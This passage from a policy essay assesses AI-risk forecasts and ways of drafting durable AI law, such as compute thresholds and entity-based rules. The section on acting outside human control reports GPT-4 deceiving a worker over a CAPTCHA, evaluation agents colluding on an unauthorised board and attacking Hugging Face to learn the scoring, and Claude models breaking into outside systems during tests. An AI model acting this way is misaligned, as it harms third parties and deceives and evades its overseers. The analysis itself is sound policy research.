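Even so, the drafters of 2023 and 2024 were right about the ability. The harm that SB 1047 described has apparently not happened.

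### Acting outside human control

There was little early evidence that AI models could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the evaluators who later founded METR tested it for these abilities and found it ineffective at all of them. In one well-known episode, GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment to get a human worker to help it with a CAPTCHA, but the testers had set up the task.

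The agents that broke into Hugging Face did much more without being asked. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI was running them in a cybersecurity evaluation and believed they were isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack that lasted several days. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

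Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a human configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One outside partner had built all four tests.

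Models that attack a real company because their developer said it was fake have an excuse. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. The setup is harder to blame in a separate case, where the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

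Anthropic was also slow to find one of its own cases. It first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. An incident-reporting deadline usually starts when the company learns of the incident, so it would not have helped during the seven months before Anthropic found the fourth one.

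These events match some forecasts better than others. Anthropic's four cases do not fit the wording of Biden's order, which referred to evading control "through means of deception or obfuscation". They come closer to SB 1047's broader definition of a safety incident. None of them resembles the human extinction that some of the bill's supporters feared. In all of these incidents, the models used forbidden means to pursue tasks that people had given them.

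### Biological weapons

Two experiments from January 2024 found little sign that models could help with biological weapons. RAND had teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and others with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. OpenAI tested 100 people, half with biology doctorates and half students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

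In Anthropic's May 2025 trial, Claude Opus 4 made people's plans about two and a half times better, but the trial tested only writing. That summer the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 novices, who worked on harmless tasks that require similar skills. About 5 percent of those with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. The models seemed to help somewhat with individual steps.

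The trial is the most direct public evidence, and it counts against the forecast. But so few people in either group finished that it could have missed a moderate effect, and the models it used are now more than a year out of date. The forecast remains unproven, and companies have applied safeguards to newer models mostly because they could not rule the ability out.

### Automating AI research

The rules that anticipated AI's ability to do AI research are mainly company policies, such as the threshold Anthropic set in October 2024. A month later, METR published a comparison of AI agents and human experts on seven research-engineering tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high when both had 32 hours.

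Two years on, public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The length of task they can complete at that rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

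A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. So AI can now do much of the engineering in AI research, but the evidence that it can run a whole project is much weaker.

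### Deepfakes and subliminal messages

Texas passed the first American law on election deepfakes in 2019, and California followed a few months later. The technology was real, but people mostly used it to make pornography, which made up 96 percent of the 14,678 deepfake videos that the company Deeptrace counted online that year.

Political deepfakes did appear, but they seem to have mattered much less than lawmakers feared. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and EU elections of 2024, and no sign that it changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated that year. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases from elections around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. AI tools have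 improved since then, so these findings may not hold for later elections.

The first ban in the EU's 2021 proposal covered subliminal manipulation, the clearest case of an anticipated ability that didn't turn out to be real. Psychologists had found that messages people don't consciously notice have at most small and brief effects, and no AI product is known to have had stronger or longer-lasting ones.

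Chatbots instead persuaded people openly. In experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 people discussed politics with 19 language models. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims and tended to be less accurate. A ban on subliminal techniques would not cover such persuasion, though the EU's later wording on deceptive techniques might if the falsehoods were deliberate.

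### When the forecast is right and the rule still fails

Any score based on this record would depend on how narrowly each forecast is worded, as with the "black boxes" of 1998. The six abilities are also not a random sample of what lawmakers have predicted.

Even when lawmakers correctly anticipate an ability, a rule works only if its trigger covers the systems that have that ability and the duties it imposes do some good.

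| Ability | Has it appeared? | Did a trigger catch it? | Did the rule require anything useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | SB 53 covers only models above 10^26 operations, however well they hack | Published risk assessments, but no report of an ordinary break-in |
| Acting outside human control | Yes, during tests | Disputed in the EU | An incident report, if the EU's Act applies |
| Help with biological weapons | Unproven | Company policies applied early | Probably: filters and protection against theft |
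| Automating AI research | Partly | Mainly company policies | Safeguards that the companies choose |
| Election deepfakes | Yes, with little measured effect | Texas's 2019 law covers only video | Labels and bans, but a judge struck down California's 2024 laws |
| Subliminal manipulation | No | Nothing to catch | Not against open persuasion |

Texas lawmakers correctly anticipated election deepfakes, but their law did not cover audio. The best-known American election deepfake, the January 2024 call in President Biden's voice, was audio, so the Texas law would not have applied even if the caller had targeted Texans. The federal robocall law of 1991 did apply to the call.

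The break-ins expose a similar weakness in rules for frontier models. They happened during tests, which the EU's AI Act may exempt. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* counts losing control of models used only inside a company among the most serious risks that product-style rules miss.

SB 1047 might not have done much better. The version that Newsom vetoed did not require a risk assessment before a developer used a model only for training or "reasonable evaluation". Its safety protocol and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents might have covered the Hugging Face agents, but only if their models crossed the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The January incident at Anthropic involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If that is one of the Claude models below the threshold, the bill would not have covered it.

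Thresholds aimed at the largest developers will also miss an ability once it spreads. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability. Its later tests found a smaller gap, but the institute warned that this might not hold after the most recent jumps in the best models' abilities. A small company that releases an open-weight model may fall below every threshold in SB 53, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

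In biology, by contrast, safeguards may be worthwhile even if the ability never appears. When Anthropic added filters to Opus 4, it did not know whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The filters may have prevented a catastrophe if the model was dangerous, and if it was harmless, they will have used some computing power and inconvenienced some biologists. A ban on releasing the model would have been much harder to justify on the same evidence.

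### The evidence dilemma

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that risks once thought hypothetical have become "serious, documented concerns" in the year since SB 53 passed. Their examples are models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. That description is fair for cybersecurity and loss of control, but it would be too strong for biological weapons.

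They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know about risks and having government bodies check their claims, so that later laws can be based on better evidence.

The approach is sensible, but SB 53's incident-reporting duty did not produce the most important evidence of the law's first year. The public learned about the break-ins from the companies' disclosures and from METR, and about Zero Energy from a British institute. The Carnegie report says that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

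Kapoor and colleagues want a range of defences, but would put more of the effort into society's resilience, which they call the most neglected. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast those abilities transform society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which two of them compare AI to electricity and the internet.

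Election deepfakes support this view. The tools became cheap and good, but campaigns and voters did not change nearly as fast. Cyberattacks fit it less well, since an attacker can use a new tool without waiting for a hospital or bank to reorganise itself. The delays are mostly on the defenders' side, where people have to learn about a flaw, test the repair and install it on thousands of machines. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less than a day to break into Zero Energy.

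## Would neutral wording or regular revision keep rules matched to the technology?

A hospital can usually install a fix for a software flaw within weeks of learning about it, but a legislature may take years to fix a flaw in a law. The 180-day rule for email, for example, has been out of date since about 2004. To avoid such delays, lawmakers have tried writing rules general enough to cover new technology without an amendment, or arranging in advance for somebody to revise the rules.

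### What "neutral" means

In the late 1990s, governments began to say that rules on information technology should be technology-neutral. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) tested this slogan on electronic signatures, the constitutional secrecy of communications, and bans on tools for computer crime. Koops concluded that a law should be general enough about technology to last while still letting people know what it requires.

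Wording that covers future technology is harder to interpret than wording that names existing technology. The Dutch constitution of 1983 protected letters, telephone calls and telegrams. That list was easy to understand, but it left out email, and the Netherlands widened the text only in 2022. A right to "private communication" would have covered email from the start, but people would have argued for years over what counts as private.

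Koops would have the statute set an open-ended duty, lower-level rules explain what it means for current technology, and officials evaluate the rules periodically. The EU built much of its AI Act this way and ran into the main difficulty, which is that a company can't do much with a duty to make its system "accurate" until somebody decides how accurate it must be. The standards that were supposed to explain this were late, and the EU then postponed the duties.

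Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that people used "technology neutrality" in several senses. A law called neutral can ignore technology altogether, as the law of theft mostly does. It can regulate one technology without favouring any version of it. Or it can set a requirement that only one version currently meets, in the hope that others will meet it later. A legislature could give legal force to any electronic mark, or only to signatures with a level of security that only cryptographic keys provide, and call either law neutral.

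"Neutrality" also took on different meanings in the debate over the AI Act. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) reports that the European Commission called its definition of AI neutral because it was meant to cover future techniques. France, Germany and Italy later appealed to neutrality to oppose two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, saying the Act regulated "the application of AI and not the technology as such".

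Settling on one meaning would make such debates clearer, but it would not necessarily make a law last. The main definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 were neutral in the strictest sense, but they stopped working well once companies sold the line and internet access together. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, offers an explanation. Lawmakers debate a policy with a typical setting in mind, which the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel call the "imagined regulatory scene". When people start using technology differently, that setting changes. The law's wording may still apply, but it no longer balances competing interests as lawmakers intended.

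The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses goes further and doubts that "technology" is a useful target for regulation at all. Definitions of it are extremely broad. Crootof and Ard's covers any tool, process or technique that extends human capability, including a pencil. People want rules because somebody may get hurt, cheated or deprived of a right, and those reasons apply whether or not technology is involved. New technology matters to lawmakers because it lets people do things that existing law handles badly. On this view, lawmakers should look for the rules that no longer fit and repair them.

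Repairing existing rules is good advice for hiring software, since discrimination law already exists. It is less helpful when the technology poses a danger before anyone has put it to use. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, part of the difficulty was that there were few existing rules on testing AI models.

### Relying on general law

The most neutral option is to pass no new law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the existing law of negligence, contract, property and fraud can deal with AI, as it dealt with earlier inventions. Dickinson finds that people have marveled at inventions, then feared them, then regulated them, from the printing press to ChatGPT. Dickinson argues that legislators cannot gather the scattered, changing information needed to write good detailed rules. The largest companies have the most influence over the rules, and agencies then find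 them too cumbersome to update. Judges can instead adapt general principles one case at a time.

General law has also had gaps. In 1977 the Supreme Court of Virginia overturned the conviction of Charles Lund, a doctoral student who had used his university's computer without permission. The court held that the state's larceny law did not cover computer time, because nobody can pick it up and carry it away. Judges could have stretched the old crime to cover this, but they are rightly reluctant to do so when someone may go to prison.

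Congress began to fill such gaps in 1984 with the law that became the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The first version protected only national-security secrets, financial records and government computers. Later amendments used broader terms. Since 1996, the Act has made it a crime to obtain information from any "protected computer" by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. The term "protected computer" now covers practically every computer on the internet.

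The Act's definition of a computer is neutral enough that Congress never had to amend it for smartphones. It exempts typewriters, pocket calculators and similar devices but covers nearly everything else that processes data. In 2005 a federal appeals court observed that it included every mobile phone, every iPod and "every wireless base station in the corner coffee shop".

The trouble came from the word "authorization", which the Act does not define. Websites and employers decide what they authorise, so prosecutors could treat a breach of a website's terms or an office computer policy as a federal crime. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a literal reading would mean that hundreds of millions of Americans break the law every week by sharing a password with a partner or looking at social media at work.

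Some people were prosecuted on that theory. In 2008 a jury convicted Lori Drew of misdemeanours for violating MySpace's terms of service with a fake profile that was used to torment a 13-year-old girl, who then killed herself. The judge threw out the verdict because the same reading would have made criminals of a great many ordinary users. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose.

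Dickinson uses the Act as a case study in the dangers of special laws for technology, but it is also an example of neutral drafting. Judges eventually narrowed it, as Dickinson would have them do with general law, but that took 25 years from the 1996 amendment. The Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", was hardly more precise, and courts have applied it to railways, oil and software. Judges had to narrow that law too, because almost any contract restrains trade to some extent.

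A very broad law can also miss an important case. The Act covers almost every American's phone, but a prosecutor would struggle to apply it to the 700 AI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The crime of unauthorised access requires intent, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to break in.

### The case for naming the technology

Law professor Paul Ohm argued in 2010 that laws authorising government surveillance should often name the technology. Intelligence officials had argued the opposite. Under a 1978 law, the National Security Agency (NSA) often needed a court order to monitor a foreigner's calls if they travelled through the United States by cable, but not if they travelled by satellite. Officials said this distinction had become arbitrary because nearly all overseas calls had gone by satellite in 1978 and had since moved to fibre-optic cable. Congress removed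 the distinction for foreign targets in 2007 and 2008.

Critics replied that cables had also carried a large share of overseas calls in 1978. If so, Congress might have treated cables differently on purpose. Ohm did not settle which history was right. He thought Congress had not examined the question properly because it assumed neutrality was obviously desirable.

Ohm also cited a 1994 law that requires telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap. Congress was thinking about digital telephone switches and said little about the internet in its hearings, but it wrote the law in general terms. In 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband and internet telephone services, over the objections of universities and libraries, and a court upheld the decision.

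A specific law would have forced officials to return to Congress and explain what they needed. Ohm calls this a "technology sunset", because the law expires when people stop using the technology it names. He accepts that drafters can be too specific. In 2002 Congress required reports on the FBI's email-monitoring tool and identified it by its model name, "DCS 1000". Ohm prefers an earlier provision that covered such devices on any "packet-switched data network".

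A technology sunset is safe only if something reasonable takes over afterwards. For that, Ohm relies on the Constitution's limits on searches, which are vague enough to make government lawyers cautious, and on phone companies' fear of lawsuits. The 180-day rule for email weakens his argument, because it still applied after people moved to webmail, and a court didn't intervene until 2010.

Ohm was also writing about laws that authorise and limit the government, so the argument does not carry over easily to AI law, where the main worry is usually what companies may do. When a wiretapping power expires, officials have less power, but when a duty on AI companies expires, the companies have more freedom, whether or not their products have become safer.

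### Neutrality in the AI Act

Ojanen's study is the most direct attempt to test technology neutrality on an AI law. It compares how officials, companies and campaigners used the terms "technology neutrality" and "future-proof" in nine policy documents, including the final AI Act. It then judges whether the Act's scope can cover new systems, whether the Act helps people anticipate new risks, and whether its enforcement can last and adapt.

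Ojanen finds that the Commission's 2021 proposal was largely neutral in scope because it regulated uses, whatever technique a system relied on. That approach failed to account for general-purpose models. The later duties on those models departed from neutrality by singling out one kind of AI and treating the most heavily trained models more strictly. Ojanen argues that the Act would have been severely outdated without these duties. They made the law broader, although people usually expect technology-specific rules to be too narrow.

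The results on the other two criteria are more mixed. The neutral duties for high-risk systems depend on private standards bodies and on companies' assessments of "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which companies have a reason to underreport. The Commission can amend parts of the Act without a new law, which helps the Act adapt but moves political choices away from elected representatives.

The argument about scope convincingly explains how the Act changed. It can't show that the Act will last, since the study appeared only about a year after the Act came into force, and Ojanen calls its durability "merely potential". The finding also depends on what counts as neutral. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform many different tasks, without naming a technique. The technology-specific part is the threshold of 10^25 operations, which is also the part most likely to go out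 of date. The study therefore makes a good case for covering a new kind of product explicitly, but a weaker one for identifying it by a technical measure.

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* rejects the aim of future-proofing rules. It argues that nobody can predict the properties that emerge in AI systems, yet the EU keeps writing rules as if progress were linear. If that is right, how quickly and how well officials can revise a rule matters more than the quality of its first draft.

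### Reviews, delegated powers and expiry dates

California's Department of Technology must make its first yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions by January 2027, but only the Legislature can change them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, more than two years after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, an ability that required 10^26 training operations when he signed the law will require fewer than 2 × 10^24 by January 2028.

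Reviews have a poor record in the United States. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that agencies often treat them as a formality, though some other countries do better and many experts still recommend them. Reviews probably work better when they have an automatic consequence. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking digital locks but has officials grant exemptions every three years, and an exemption lapses unless they renew it. In 2012 they did not renew one that let people unlock new mobile phones for use with another carrier. The public protested, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014.

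The EU gives the Commission more power than California gives its department. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself to account for better training methods or faster chips. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within a few months. The Commission can also add high-risk uses to the Act's list, but only in areas the list already covers, such as employment. It cannot add a banned use, so the 2026 ban on "nudification" apps required an amending law.

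An agency with delegated power can act quickly but still use that power badly. The FCC, for example, had enough discretion to reclassify broadband whenever the presidency changed hands, and it did so without much new evidence about the technology.

Expiry dates put pressure on legislators instead. When Congress changed the surveillance law in 2007, it made the change last only six months because members worried that they were rushing. Less than a year later, Congress replaced the change with a fuller law that had its own expiry date, which it has since extended several times. Renewal often becomes routine, but a deadline can help if the public learns something in the meantime. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The provision the agency relied on was due to expire in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection when it renewed the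 provision.

Another method is to state the law's purpose in its text, so that courts can use it to interpret unclear words. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends this for compute thresholds, but says there is little evidence on how well purpose clauses work. The preamble to the EU's directive on genetically modified organisms helped judges decide that gene-edited plants were not exempt. But a purpose clause cannot bring a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations under a rule that starts at 10^26, and it often lists purposes that conflict. Article 1 of the AI Act includes both a high level of protection for health and safety and support for innovation, so lawyers on each side of the dispute over tests at OpenAI and Anthropic can cite the purpose that supports their case.

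### Two chips and a cut line

The best-known case of fast revision concerns AI chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell advanced chips to China. A chip needed one if it met both of two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- Its processing score was 4,800 or more. The score was the number of trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

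Nvidia's A100 chip could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia later made the H800, a similarly modified version of its more powerful H100.

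The slower data exchange took the new chips outside the rule, but a developer could still train a large model on H800s with some extra engineering. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

The Commerce Department closed the gap in October 2023. It dropped the condition on data exchange, kept the processing score, and added a measure of processing power relative to chip area. It skipped the usual wait, so the restriction applied to the A800 and H800 within a week of the announcement. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the new limit, she would "control it the very next day."

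Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 (296 × 8), just under the 2,400 at which the lighter of the new controls could apply. It was much slower at arithmetic than the H800 but read data from memory quickly, which helps in running a trained model. The government did not require a licence for it until April 2025, under a new administration, and said in July that it would grant licences after all.

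Nvidia got around the first rule in about a month, and officials took a year to respond. Even that response, far faster than most lawmaking, depended on unusual conditions. Only a few companies design such chips, they publish the specifications, and export officials can change rules without the long public consultation that most agencies must hold. Officials revising a threshold for AI models would have much less information. Public estimates of Claude's training compute were typically too high until Anthropic's disclosure, so even a diligent official might have seen no need to lower the threshold.

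### Regulating the company

A rule could also avoid describing the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

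Ball and Ramakrishnan object to model-based triggers for reasons beyond the problems with counting compute. Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a spy steal a training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models that together are more dangerous than one large model. A trigger based on dangerous abilities also gives developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one brings new duties. They object to use-based rules too, because a bill such as Texas's HB 1709 could have required a small business to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media.

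Under this proposal, officials would not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A company could regularly report the major new abilities it had found and the tests and precautions it had used. The proposal compares AI developers to banks, whose products change too fast for regulators to approve each one. A change in a drug maker's procedures, by contrast, does not make drugs that have already left the factory riskier.

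Banking also shows that a trigger based on company size, though easy to check, can be set at the wrong level. After the financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it got into trouble, and its collapse in March 2023 set off a wider panic. Regulators could have applied more of the strict rules to a bank of that size but had chosen not to.

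Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the objection that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. They say courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to companies that spend much less. Their text also still relies on descriptions of the technology. It defines the spending that counts by referring to "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" and to abilities comparable to human cognition. Lawyers could argue about those words too, though a company spending billions on AI would have trouble claiming that none of that spending qualified.

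### Waiting for an event

Liability law makes a company pay when its carelessness or a defective product injures someone, whatever technology caused the injury. It therefore covers new inventions without amendment, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. But the victim has to know what happened and prove who was responsible. Liability is also a weaker deterrent against a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it.

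An incident-reporting rule can apply before anyone is hurt if its bar is low enough. Since 2022, American banks have had to tell their regulator within 36 hours about a computer failure or attack that seriously disrupts their business. The duty depends on the disruption, so it would also apply if an AI agent caused it. SB 53 has a reporting duty too, but its definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. A lower bar might be a model gaining access to someone else's computer without permission. This wording has no threshold that a more efficient model could fall below.

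The table applies each method to the events of 2026. The last three rows assume that a law with suitable duties had been in force since January.

| Method | What it would have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review under SB 53 | Nothing, since the first recommendations are due in 2027 | Claude models below 10^26 operations |
| EU power to change the compute threshold | Capable models below 10^25, if officials had lowered it | The break-ins, if the Act exempts testing |
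| Fast amendment, as with chips | Claude models below 10^26, if officials had known the figures | A model whose compute the developer kept secret |
| Expiry date or purpose clause | Probably nothing within the year | Anything clearly outside the law's text |
| Company spending over $1 billion | All of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and their internal tests | Companion apps and open-weight models from small companies |
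| Liability for harm | Losses from the break-ins, and injuries to chatbot users, if victims could prove fault | Dangerous abilities that had not yet hurt anyone |
| Incident reports with a low bar | The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere | GPT-6.2 Astra's success on a simulated network, and any break-in nobody noticed |

California could get much of the benefit of a company-based rule by changing SB 53 slightly. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid in which one model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law, and the duties then cover everything it does. SB 53 already identifies companies this way, but most of its duties apply only to the individual models above that threshold. If the Legislature extended those duties to a covered company's other models, Anthropic would have to publish a risk report for each new Claude model, however little compute was used to train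 it.
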